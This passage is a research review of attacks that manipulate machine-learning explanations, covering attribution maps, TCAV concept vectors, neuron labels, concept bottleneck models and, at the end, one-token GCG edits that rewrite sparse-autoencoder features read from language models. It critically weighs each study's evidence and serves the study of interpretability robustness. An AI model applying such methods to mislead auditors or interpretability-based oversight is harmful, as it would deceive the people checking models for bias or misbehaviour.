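where $x$ is a colour value in the original, $\bar{x}$ is the matching value in the cat picture and $\alpha$ is the strength of the blend. All other values stay as they were. At the lowest strength tested, $\alpha=0.03$, no value can move by more than 3% of the brightness range, which is about the usual budget of 8.

Pesce and Wei drew their test images from 500 ImageNet classes and blended each image with three different pictures of its runner-up class. They tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them through attention. Their score adds up the absolute changes in the explanation and divides by the total size of the original explanation. The baseline is Gaussian noise. These are the results for $\alpha=0.03$ with the top 10% of positive features:

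| Network | Explanation | Change after the attack | Change after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain gradient | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 40.7% | 38.7% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B16 | Plain gradient | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B16 | Integrated gradients | 37.9% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% | 31.5% |

DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images.

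Pesce and Wei's attack did two to three times as much damage as noise on the transformer but barely beat noise on ResNet-18, so their claim that it significantly outperforms the baseline holds only for the transformer. With only the top 1% of features, noise did more damage than the attack on ResNet-18 to both integrated gradients (17.5% against 14.0%) and DeepLIFT SHAP (15.1% against 11.5%). The noisy images also stayed slightly closer to the originals according to SSIM, so the attack's small lead at 10% may come partly from making a larger change.

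Stronger blends change the explanations more. At $\alpha=0.15$, with the same 10% of features, the plain gradient changed by 111.9% on the transformer and 75.9% on ResNet-18. These percentages overstate the visible change if the map's scale also changes, because a map whose values all tripled would register a 200% change but look the same. Stronger blends are also easier to notice because they change the model's confidence more. The average change in confidence was about one percentage point at the settings in the table, but almost 17 points on ResNet-18 at the strongest settings.

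### Redirecting CLIP's heatmaps

Babadi and Karimipour (2026) tried a more ambitious attack on CLIP, designed to steer a heatmap towards a chosen word. They measured success by intersection over union (IoU), the number of top patches that two maps share divided by the number that appear in either. A lower IoU means a stronger attack. The table gives their results for three CLIP models, and the figures in brackets show roughly what share of the top patches stayed in the top set.

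| Image collection | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 (66%) | 0.45 (62%) | 0.55 (71%) |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 (91%) | 0.87 (93%) | 0.73 (84%) |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 (76%) | 0.56 (71%) | 0.58 (74%) |

The attack displaced about a third of the top patches on ImageNet, but as few as 7% on Flickr30k. Babadi and Karimipour don't state how many images they used or give a random-noise baseline. Noise within the same budget might also displace some of these patches, so the table alone doesn't show how much the optimisation contributed.

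Babadi and Karimipour's test of the attack's components raises a further doubt. The full attack gave an IoU of 0.786, the steering term alone gave 0.818, and the version without the steering term gave 0.724. A lower IoU means that more of the top patches moved, so the version without the steering term moved them most. They describe the results as if a higher IoU meant a stronger attack. All three values are exactly what a single image with 50 top patches would give if 44, 45 and 42 of them stayed in place, so the comparison may rest on two or three patches. The steering term raised the image's similarity to the target word only from 0.236 to 0.241.

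The evidence that predictions stayed the same is also weaker than it looks. Babadi and Karimipour report that no probability changed by more than 0.004, but even smaller changes can flip the label. In their comparison with ordinary attacks, FGSM flipped it in all four tests while changing no probability by more than 0.0016. This is probably because they convert CLIP's similarities into probabilities without the usual scaling, which spreads the probability almost evenly over the classes, so a tiny change can reorder them.

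That comparison does include two clearer cases, one for each of two models, in which the attack preserved the label. In one, the attack steered the heatmap for an aeroplane towards "ground", and only about 37% of the top patches stayed in place. The attack can work well on some images, but it's unclear how often.

### Text, graphs and tables

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, attacked text by swapping words. They tested the attack on five datasets of news and reviews and six architectures, including the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The attack first masks each word in turn to see which ones affect the explanation most. Starting with those, it tries up to 15 synonyms per word and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the label. It needs only the model's outputs and explanations.

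Their baseline picks both the words and the synonyms at random, under the same grammatical restrictions. The attack clearly outperformed it on every dataset, model and explanation method they tested. Because any synonym can change an explanation somewhat, this comparison is better evidence that the optimisation has an effect than a comparison with unaltered text would be. Choosing the right synonym mattered more than choosing which word to replace first.

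Some of the substitutions are not synonyms. In one example, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton" in a news story about Romanians pitching a military base to Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary. The correlation between the word importances before and after the attack was −0.07, while the model's confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. A reader would notice that the story now concerns a different politician. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem by using language models to propose more fluent substitutions and by judging each change in the explanation relative to how perceptible the edit is.

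An attacker can alter a graph, such as a network of linked accounts, by adding or removing links. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) attacked a two-layer network that classifies nodes. They used PGExplainer, which explains a prediction with a small set of important links, partly because an earlier comparison had found its explanations the least unstable. Their white-box attack searches for a few links to add or remove that keep the prediction roughly constant but change the explanation. Earlier studies had changed links at random or changed the prediction too. The optimised attack produced very different explanations on several datasets.

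There are fewer clear tests on tabular data. The gap attack of Chen and colleagues displaced a smaller share of the top features on tables of personal data than on images. This suggests tables are harder to attack, but a table has far fewer features than an image has pixels, so more of the overlap between the top features before and after the attack may be due to chance.

Most of the well-known attacks on explanations of tabular models, such as the one by Slack and colleagues, change the model rather than the input. The attacks in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) don't need access to the training data, but they also alter the model, by shuffling its outputs. Yuan and Dasgupta prove that exact Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, can't detect the shuffling, though the estimates sometimes do. These results don't show how far a small change to one applicant's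 data could move the explanation of an unaltered model.

### Which explanations and architectures resist?

No attribution method has resisted attack in every experiment. Integrated gradients did best against optimised attacks on SqueezeNet, but Dombrowski and colleagues could still make them match a chosen map. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50 with attack budgets from 2 to 16. In those tests, methods that average gradients over randomly altered copies of the image were more robust than integrated gradients and the plain gradient on most scores.

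Some summaries overstate the experimental results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues produced arbitrarily large changes in gradient maps, gradient × input and Grad-CAM. Neither group tested Grad-CAM. The changes also can't be arbitrarily large when the maps sum to one, because the absolute differences between two such maps add up to at most two.

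The evidence on which architectures are more robust is mixed. In Pesce and Wei's tests with the top 10% of features, the weakest noise changed the transformer's maps less than ResNet-18's. The strongest noise changed the transformer's maps more with DeepLIFT SHAP (94.5% against 73.6%), and the strongest blend did so with all three explanation methods. For text, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues found no architecture significantly more robust when explained with gradients or integrated gradients. Attention weights seemed more robust in transformers than in an older recurrent network with one attention layer. Within BERT, attention weights were easier to change in later layers than in earlier ones.

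### Transfer and black-box attacks

An attack transfers if a perturbation computed for one model or explanation method also works on another. Babadi and Karimipour tested this between CLIP models. Perturbations made for ViT-B/32 worked almost equally well on ViT-B/16, leaving about 74% of the top patches in place, compared with 73% on ViT-B/32 itself. Perturbations made for ViT-L/14 left 64% in place on that model but 92% on ViT-B/32, which is close to no effect. The test had no noise baseline, so even the better transfers are hard to interpret. Babadi and Karimipour also show altered heatmaps from three other explanation methods, but note that these methods give diffuse, unreliable maps for CLIP even without an attack.

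In the text experiments, edits made for one model and explanation method usually disrupted the explanations of others more than the baseline of random synonym replacements did. In some cases, with about 10% of the words replaced, they lowered the correlation by about 0.4 more than the baseline. But they were much less effective than attacks made directly for the target. On graphs, the perturbations that Li and colleagues optimised against PGExplainer also changed the explanations from GradCAM, GNNExplainer and SubgraphX.

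A black-box attacker's disadvantage depends on how many queries they can make. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, used an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of an image and moves towards those that score best. With only the classifier's raw scores and the explanation map, they made several explanation methods produce a chosen map. This targeted attack doesn't require the model's weights, but such a search usually takes many queries. eXIAA avoids the search but doesn't let the attacker choose the final map. Pesce and Wei didn't run a white-box attack for comparison, so their results don't show how much more damage an attacker with the weights could do.

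Some attackers know even less. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, changed graph explanations with limited knowledge of the explanation method. For text, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues compiled a fixed list of word replacements, such as "avowed" for "said" and "tar" for "oil", from successful attacks on half of their test data. The list changed explanations on the other half more than random synonyms did, without any queries. Hiding both the weights and the explanations would not stop this attack, though a reader might well notice the odd wording.

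## How are concept-based explanations attacked?

An attacker can distort an attribution map only by changing the input or the model. A concept-based explanation also depends on the images that define each concept, and the main attacks on post-hoc concept explanations alter those images. Attacks that alter the input have mostly targeted models that first predict concepts and then use them to predict the class.

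### How example images become a class score

In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method by Kim and colleagues, the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate images of a concept from random images by their activations in one layer $\ell$. The concept activation vector (CAV) $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the concept side.

Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ and $h_k$ the function by which the rest of the network turns those activations into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

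$$S_k(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f_\ell(x)\big)\cdot v.$$

If it is positive, a small step in the concept's direction raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this holds:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k:\;S_k(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score of 1 for stripes and zebras means that more stripes would raise the zebra score in every zebra photograph. But a random vector can also score near 1 if the gradients are similar on all zebra photographs, because its sensitivity will then be positive on nearly all of them or nearly none. Analysts therefore use a statistical test, described in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), to check whether a concept's scores differ from those of random vectors.

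An attacker could interfere with four parts of this calculation: the network, the concept images, the random images and the images of the class. Brown and Kvinge list the same four but attack only the concept images.

### A CAV worked out by hand

The simplest CAV is the average activation of the concept images minus that of the random images, which requires no classifier. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that this difference of means is closely related to other CAVs. With equal numbers of concept and random images, the FastCAV method gives a vector in the same direction but half as long. Ridge regression, a common way of fitting a linear classifier, gives nearly the same direction if large weights are penalised heavily.

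Suppose the layer has only two activations. They average $(2,1)$ over the concept images and $(0,0)$ over the random images, so $v=(2,1)$. If the class gradient is $(1,-1)$ on every image of the class, the sensitivity is $2-1=1$ and the TCAV score is 1.

Now an attacker alters the concept images so that their average moves to $(0.5,1)$. The sensitivity becomes $0.5-1=-0.5$, and the TCAV score drops to 0. The concept seems to count against the class, although the network and its predictions are unchanged.

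The TCAV score depends on the direction of the push as well as its effect on distance. The attack halved the distance between the concept average and the random average. Moving the concept average straight towards the random one, to $(1,0.5)$, would also have halved it, but would have shortened the CAV without turning it. The sensitivity would then have been $0.5$, and the TCAV score would still have been 1.

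### Token pushing

Brown and Kvinge call the concept images tokens and their attack token pushing. In the untargeted version, the attacker collects images unrelated to the concept and computes their average activations $\mu_U$. The attacker then perturbs each concept image $x_i$ separately to bring its activations as close as possible to that average:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|f_\ell(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_U\big\|.$$

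The targeted version replaces $\mu_U$ with the average activations of another concept. Pictures of corgis, for example, get activations like those of honeycombed textures, so the CAV for "corgi" turns towards "honeycombed".

Neither version maximises the change in the TCAV score directly. This simplifies the attack, because the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the training of the linear classifier or guess which class the analyst will ask about. The same images can also disrupt other methods that rely on a linear classifier. However, the objective has the same value for both pushes in the worked example, because they end equally far from the random average, even though only one reverses the score. This may partly explain why the attack's success varied between classes and layers.

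Brown and Kvinge mostly attacked InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using 40 images per concept and 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. They computed $\mu_U$ from 1,000 random photographs. To make sure the result didn't depend on one choice of random images, they fitted each CAV 70 times, using a different set of 50 random photographs each time. They also used a variant of the TCAV score that averages the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones.

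The table shows how important stripes appeared to be for zebras in four layers of the network. The attacker may not know which layer the analyst will examine, so the last column gives the range of scores over attacks on seven layers.

| Layer examined | Original concept images | With random noise | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
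| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

The attack at least halved the score in most cases, even when the attacker targeted a different layer from the one the analyst examined. Noise had little effect in three of the four layers, so most of the drop there came from optimising the perturbation. In mixed3b, however, noise alone lowered the score by 0.28, about half as much as the attack did.

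The untargeted attack also made scales look less important for recognising snakes, though for green snakes the score in layer mixed3b hardly changed. In the targeted experiment, Brown and Kvinge pushed pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures towards the honeycombed texture. The scores of all three for the class "honeycomb" rose in every layer tested.

TCAV can also compare two concepts directly by using images of one in place of the random images. Brown and Kvinge found that, before the attack, stripes mattered more for zebras than dots or zigzags did. Afterwards, dots seemed far more important than stripes in every layer they examined.

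An analyst who suspects tampering might use DeepDream, which generates an image to match a chosen direction in the activations, to see what a CAV represents. In a small test, the images for attacked CAVs had strange colours but still resembled the original concept, so this check would probably not reveal the attack.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Token pushing also affects faceted feature visualisation. This method generates an image that strongly activates one neuron, and uses a CAV to steer the image towards a chosen concept. It is useful for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If $f_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of neuron $i$, the method looks for the image that maximises

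$$f_{\ell,i}(x)+v\cdot\big(f_\ell(x)\odot\nabla f_{\ell,i}(x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term makes the neuron respond, and the second favours images in which the activations responsible for that response lie along the CAV.

Brown and Kvinge generated such images for every neuron in four layers and compared the collections using a variant of the Fréchet inception distance, which uses another network to measure how different two sets of images are. The collections from two runs with different, unaltered sets of striped images were 0.26 apart. The collection produced after the attack was 1.39 from one of these and 1.34 from the other.

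But random noise on the concept images gave distances of 1.21 and 1.14, which is most of the distance the attack produced. The noisy and attacked visualisations were only 0.36 apart. Images generated without the concept were 1.08 and 0.96 away from the clean runs. So both noise and the attack seem to remove the concept's influence, and the optimised perturbation adds only a little to what noise does. The experiment is better evidence that the method is fragile than that token pushing is a strong attack.

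### Transfer to other networks

An attacker without access to the analyst's network can compute the perturbations on a different one. Brown and Kvinge perturbed striped images using InceptionV1, then ran TCAV on MobileNetV2, another convolutional network, and on a vision transformer. The importance of stripes for zebras fell significantly in all three MobileNetV2 layers they examined and in four of the five transformer blocks. They tested only this concept and class. They give no noise comparison for these two networks, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the optimised perturbation.

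In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) repeated the targeted attack on GoogleNet, also called InceptionV1, pushing dotted images towards "striped" in the layer mixed5a. The attack raised the TCAV score of dots for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96 in that layer and from 0.46 to 0.75 on average over all layers. They were evaluating a method that combines CAVs from several layers, and the attack raised that method's scores less.

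Even on unaltered images, the scores they measured for dots and zebras varied between layers, with a standard deviation of 0.22. In the layer mixed4e, every concept they tried scored highly for zebras, including the irrelevant ones. An analyst who looked only at that layer could conclude that dots matter for zebras even if nobody had tampered with the images.

### Choosing the random images

A CAV depends on the random images as much as on the concept images. In the worked example, moving the average for the random images from $(0,0)$ to $(1.5,0)$ gives $v=(2,1)-(1.5,0)=(0.5,1)$. The attack on the concept images produced the same CAV, so the sensitivity is again $-0.5$.

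An attacker might not need to alter any pixels to do this. Suppose the attacker supplies the "random" photographs, and most of them show African grassland. The CAV for stripes would then point away from grassland as well as towards stripes. If the classifier treats grassland as evidence for zebras, stripes would look less important than they are. Refitting the CAV with many random sets doesn't help if the attacker has chosen the whole pool they are drawn from.

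Schnoor and colleagues argue that earlier work has largely overlooked this dependence. Their attack picks a sign $s_k=\pm1$ for each class, and then looks for a CAV $w$ that gives as many of that class's images as possible the opposite sign. With $X^{(k)}$ as a matrix that has one row per image of class $k$, the attacker minimises the number of positive entries in

$$s_k\,X^{(k)}w,$$

summed over all classes. In practice, they replace the count with a smooth logistic function. As printed, the rows of $X^{(k)}$ are activations, whereas TCAV's sensitivities use gradients, so anyone reproducing the attack on TCAV should check which of the two to use.

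In an experiment on three classes of CIFAR-10 images and one layer of ResNet-18, two different choices of signs produced visibly different distributions of sensitivities. This is a worst case, because the attack works on the network's internal activations. A real attacker would still have to find or make photographs that lead to the desired CAV, and the experiment doesn't show how hard that is.

Even without an attacker, the choice of random images introduces some error. Schnoor and colleagues show that the covariance of a difference-of-means CAV is $\Sigma_N/n_N+\Sigma_C/n_C$, where $\Sigma_N$ and $\Sigma_C$ are the covariances of the activations for random and concept images, and $n_N$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of images. If both activations in the worked example vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, then the sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.6 when the CAV is fitted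 to 40 concept images and 50 random ones. The sensitivity's true value is 1, so it would be negative in about 5% of fits, assuming a normal distribution.

The TCAV score exaggerates such errors because it counts a sensitivity of 0.1 fully and a sensitivity of $-0.1$ not at all. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) call this jump at zero a basic flaw and replace it with a smooth function. For example, a logistic function would turn the two sensitivities into 0.52 and 0.48. The smoother score should vary less from one random set to the next, but it also has a gradient that an attacker can follow.

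### Giving neurons the wrong labels

Some explanation methods describe individual neurons instead of directions. Network Dissection runs a set of probing images through the network and finds the regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. It compares these regions with masks that show where each concept appears, and labels the neuron with the concept whose masks overlap the regions most. MILAN generates a description in words from the images that activate the neuron most strongly.

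Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, attack both methods by altering the probing images. Let $A_{i,c}(x)$ be the average activation of neuron $i$ over the pixels of image $x$ that show concept $c$. To change the neuron's label from $c$ to $t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;A_{i,c}(x+\delta)-A_{i,t}(x+\delta)$$

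by projected gradient descent. The neuron then responds less to its real concept and more to the false one. In one example, a neuron in a scene classifier that responded to buses received the label "beds".

The attack changed the explanations of more than 80% of neurons by altering less than 10% of the probing images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale) changed the explanations of up to 28% of neurons in the deeper layers.

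The same noise changed 28% of MILAN's labels but only about 6% of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer. An optimised attack with a budget of 4/255 changed 96% of the Network Dissection labels tested in that layer. Almost all of the damage to Network Dissection therefore comes from the optimisation, unlike with faceted feature visualisation.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a plausible motive for an attack. An auditor might check whether a model is biased by looking for neurons that respond to particular skin colours. Auditors can't collect suitable images for every task, so they may rely on images from the model's developer. A developer who wanted to hide bias could alter those images, and an auditor who checked them by eye would see nothing wrong.

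### Attacks through the image being explained

TCAV is a poor target for an attacker who controls only one input. The score is computed over a whole class, so with 100 zebra photographs, changing one can move it by at most 0.01. The attacker also can't change the CAV this way, so to make the sensitivity negative on one image, they would have to change the gradient's direction, as from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,-3)$ in the worked example.

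An explanation that scores the concepts in a single image is a more natural target. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, attack such scores in concept bottleneck models. One part of these models predicts a score for each human-defined concept, such as "black wing", and the other predicts the class from those scores alone.

A concept bottleneck model uses its concept scores to calculate its prediction, so the scores are not a post-hoc explanation. If an attacker removes "black wing" from the scores, the second part of the model, the class predictor, predicts the bird's species without it. The explanation is then wrong about the bird but still correctly shows what the class predictor used. An attack on a post-hoc explanation can make the explanation wrong about the model as well.

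### Erasing, introducing and confounding concepts

Let $g_j(x)$ be the score of concept $j$, and suppose that the model reports a concept as present when its score reaches a threshold $\gamma$. Sinha and colleagues define three goals, all subject to a perturbation budget and an unchanged class:

- **Erasure** makes present concepts disappear. With $P$ as the set of present concepts that the attacker targets, it maximises $\sum_{j\in P}\mathbb 1[g_j(x+\delta)<\gamma]$, the number that fall below the threshold.
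- **Introduction** adds concepts that were absent. With $Q$ as the set of absent concepts that the attacker targets, it maximises $\sum_{j\in Q}\mathbb 1[g_j(x+\delta)\ge\gamma]$.
- **Confounding** maximises the sum of the two.

In practice, the attack follows the gradient of the concept scores instead of these counts, and adds a term that favours the original class. The printed algorithm for erasure increases a loss that includes the score it should lower, so anyone reusing the method needs to check the signs first.

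Sinha and colleagues used three datasets. The first has handwritten digits with 12 concepts, ten for the digit's identity and two for whether it contains straight or curved lines. The second has photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. The third has knee X-rays with 10 medical concepts, from which the model predicts how severe the patient's arthritis is.

They also compared three ways of training the model. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then the class predictor. Joint training fits both at once. Hybrid training fits only the concept predictor for the first half of training and both predictors for the second half.

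The table gives their results on up to 500 test images per dataset, excluding images that the model got wrong before the attack. "Erased" is the share of targeted concepts that disappeared. "Introduced" is the number of new concepts as a percentage of those originally present, so it can exceed 100%. "Overlap" is the number of concepts present both before and after a confounding attack, divided by the number present at either time, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

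| Training | Erased: digits | Erased: birds | Erased: knees | Introduced: digits | Introduced: birds | Overlap: digits | Overlap: birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 114% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 71% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 102% | 31% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Joint, attack that ignores concepts | 4% | 1% | 0% | 53% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.51 |

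The last row uses the same procedure without the term for the concept scores. It erased almost no concepts, so perturbing an image isn't enough to erase them. However, this does not test random noise, and for digits the procedure still introduced half as many new concepts as there were originally.

In the digit experiments, a "7" has only two concepts, its identity and a straight line. An attack that adds two more must add at least one other digit's identity, because only one other line concept is available. The jointly trained model's predicted concepts must therefore often have included two different digits while its final prediction stayed correct.

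Jointly trained models were the most vulnerable to erasure and introduction. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training leads the model to learn concepts with spurious links to the class, which are easier to manipulate. The jointly trained bird model may also have been more vulnerable because it was worse at predicting concepts before any attack, with an error of 0.13 compared with 0.07 for sequential training. This can't be the whole explanation, because on digits both models had an error of 0.03 and the jointly trained one was still more vulnerable.

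The pattern also reverses for confounding attacks on the knee X-rays, where the concepts are continuous values. The attack changed the average concept by 1.06 with sequential training and by 0.57 with joint training. Both changes are modest compared with the threshold in the erasure experiment, where a knee concept counted as erased only if its value changed by more than 2.

### How large were these perturbations?

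The budgets were 30 for digits, 0.2 for birds and 10 for knees, but their scale is unclear. The erasure attack takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001 on pixels with values from 0 to 1, so it can't change any pixel by more than 0.1. The bird budget doesn't seem to be on the same scale, because raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the share of erased concepts from 65% to 99%. If the scales were the same, the attack could never reach 0.2, and a larger budget would make no difference.

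The budgets are therefore probably on the 0 to 255 scale. In that case, a budget of 0.2 allows a change of a fifth of one brightness level, which is too small to see. Rounding would also remove the change when the attacker saved the picture as an ordinary image file. The results for birds would then apply only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers into the model.

### Why the class can survive

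A class usually depends on several concepts, so losing one need not change the prediction, and the attacker can make up for the loss by strengthening another. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) uses a model with 312 concepts and 15 bird species, in which a linear function computes the class scores from the concept scores. Keeping all 15 class scores fixed places at most 15 linear conditions on the concept scores, so they could change in at least 297 independent directions without affecting any class score. The attacker can't use all of this freedom, because the concept scores must stay between 0 and 1 and a small change to the image must be able to produce them.

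Sridhar's own attack instead changes the concepts to change the class. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes attacks that perturb the image from attacks that alter the concept scores directly. Attacks on the concept scores aim to change the prediction, so they don't produce a misleading explanation of an unchanged output. The survey lists ten bottleneck designs and marks only two as robust to perturbations.

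### What carries over to post-hoc explanations

The three goals carry over easily to concept-based explanations. An analyst can score a concept in one image after the fact by projecting the image's activations onto a CAV, and an attacker could raise or lower that score in the same way. This attack needs only first derivatives, so it should be easier than attacking a gradient map.

The success rates on bottleneck models don't apply to post-hoc concept scores. A bottleneck model predicts the class only from its concept scores, so the attacker has to change some scores while the rest still support the original class. In an ordinary classifier, the attacker could alter the projection onto the CAV while the evidence for the class remains elsewhere in the activations. This suggests that post-hoc concept scores might be even easier to manipulate, but the experiments on bottleneck models can't confirm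 it.

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate design, the post-hoc concept bottleneck, which keeps an already trained network frozen, scores images along CAV-like directions and trains a new classifier on those scores. They compared it with a standard classifier, using ResNet-50 as the frozen network in both. They made the test images with an image generator so that they could perturb either the generator's internal code or individual concepts, such as an attribute of a bird.

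On bird images, the bottleneck's predictions flipped more often than the standard classifier's at every perturbation size, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts changed. On an easier dataset, both models' predictions hardly ever changed. Against optimised attacks, the bottleneck was more robust than the standard classifier when the attacker perturbed the generator's code, but less robust when the attacker changed concepts.

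These results mostly concern predictions. The most relevant finding for explanations is that predictions flipped more often when the bottleneck's internal concept scores moved further. The number of concepts changed in the picture was a weaker predictor of flips. Random changes thus tend to affect the explanation and the prediction together. Sinha and colleagues' attacks have to change the explanation without changing the prediction, which fits with how little their attack achieved when it ignored the concept scores. Zhang and colleagues caution that real photographs may behave differently from generated ones.

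### Concepts that nobody defined in advance

Some methods find concepts automatically instead of needing an analyst to supply examples. *FastCAV* describes one such method, automatic concept-based explanations (ACE). ACE divides images of a class into patches of similar pixels, groups the patches into candidate concepts, discards some of the groups, and ranks the rest by their TCAV scores.

An attacker could alter the class images from which ACE cuts its patches, since there is no separate collection of concept images, such as striped textures, to tamper with. Token pushing might then distort the ranking, because the groups of patches serve as concept images. But if the perturbation moves a patch's activations far enough, ACE may put the patch in a different group or discard it, and the remaining patches would still represent the original concept. An effective attack would probably have to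 account for the grouping, perhaps by moving the activations of all patches of one concept together.

Matrix factorisation has no such hard boundaries between groups. An attacker could start from Vu and colleagues' attack on it, but attacking a real explanation would also require keeping the classifier's predictions on the altered images unchanged. Sparse autoencoders also find concepts without labelled examples, but analysts usually train them once on a large dataset and then apply them to new inputs, so an attacker is more likely to alter the input than the data that defines the concepts.

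## Can the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models be manipulated?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a language model's activations at one point in a text as a short list of active features, and people interpret each feature as a concept. Changing one well-chosen word can replace most of that list. It is harder to show that the new list is wrong, because the new word may also change the text's meaning.

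### From activations to features

Let $h$ be the activations of one layer at one position in the text. The SAE computes

$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula gives every feature a score, and the function $\phi$ sets most of the scores to zero. The second formula rebuilds the activations from the features that remain. Training makes $\hat h$ resemble $h$ while keeping only a few entries of $z$ above zero. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B model has about 131,000 features.

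This sparsity is why researchers interpret features as concepts. A feature that is active on only a few texts often responds to something those texts share. Researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, look for what they have in common and write a label, or have a language model write one. The website Neuronpedia publishes many of these labels.

Two versions of $\phi$ are TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest scores, and JumpReLU, which keeps each score above that feature's own threshold. Suppose the features "architecture", "travel" and "religion" score 2.0, 1.1 and 1.0. With $k=2$, a TopK SAE keeps architecture and travel. If an edit raises religion to 1.2, religion replaces travel, even though travel's score hasn't changed. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 1.05 for each feature, the same edit would add religion without removing travel.

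### A budget counted in tokens

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) introduced the main attack on these lists in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their 2026 revision, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adds more models and datasets and a test of whether the language model itself had changed.

Both versions limit the edit distance, which is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. The limit is one token in the revised version. For a text of $n$ tokens, Li and colleagues run $n+1$ attacks, $n$ that each replace a different token and one that adds a token at the end, and report the average. An attacker who could choose the position would do better than this average.

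They justify the budget by assuming that edit distance tracks meaning. If $d_x$ is the edit distance between two texts and $d_c$ the distance between their true concepts, they assume that

$$L_1\,d_x\le d_c\le L_2\,d_x$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. This is a weak foundation. A perfect synonym changes a token but no concept, which breaks the lower bound. The upper bound permits any change of meaning if $L_2$ is large enough, and adding "not" to a sentence shows that one token can change a great deal.

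### How the attack chooses a token

The attack adapts greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which other researchers developed to find prompts that make language models produce harmful text. An attack on the whole feature list can be untargeted, or it can aim to match the list of an unrelated text. Li and colleagues score both by overlap, the share of top $k$ features that two lists have in common, and set $k$ to the number of features active on the unrelated text. The attack can also target a single feature, with the goal of switching it on or off.

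Like other scores based on ranks, overlap has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth substitute, the cosine similarity between the feature scores before $\phi$ is applied. It uses the gradient of this similarity to pick 300 tokens for the position under attack. It then samples up to 200 candidates from them, runs each altered text through the model and the SAE, and keeps the one with the best true overlap if it improves on the current text. It repeats this 10 times for untargeted attacks and 30 times for targeted ones. When the attack targets a single feature, the smooth substitute is the logarithm of the feature's share after a softmax over all scores, and the attack chooses between candidates by the feature's rank.

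The untargeted attack on the whole list starts from the original text, where this gradient is zero, as it is for attribution maps. So the first round seems to amount to trying 200 arbitrary tokens and keeping the most disruptive one.

### What one token did

The revised experiments use Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU SAEs, and Meta's Llama 3 8B with a TopK SAE. The four datasets pair harmful instructions with harmless ones, business headlines with sports headlines, positive film reviews with negative ones, and sentences about art with sentences about technology. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, Li and colleagues selected 200 pairs whose feature lists overlapped by less than 30% (35% for Gemma 2 2B). They appended "The previous sentence is about" to every text and read the features at the last position, where the model should be summarising what came before.

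Untargeted attacks reduced the overlap with the original list to roughly 20–30%. This was about as low as the overlap between the original and the unrelated texts, which had been chosen because they overlapped little. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Attacks on single features succeeded for more than 60% of the features selected, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off.

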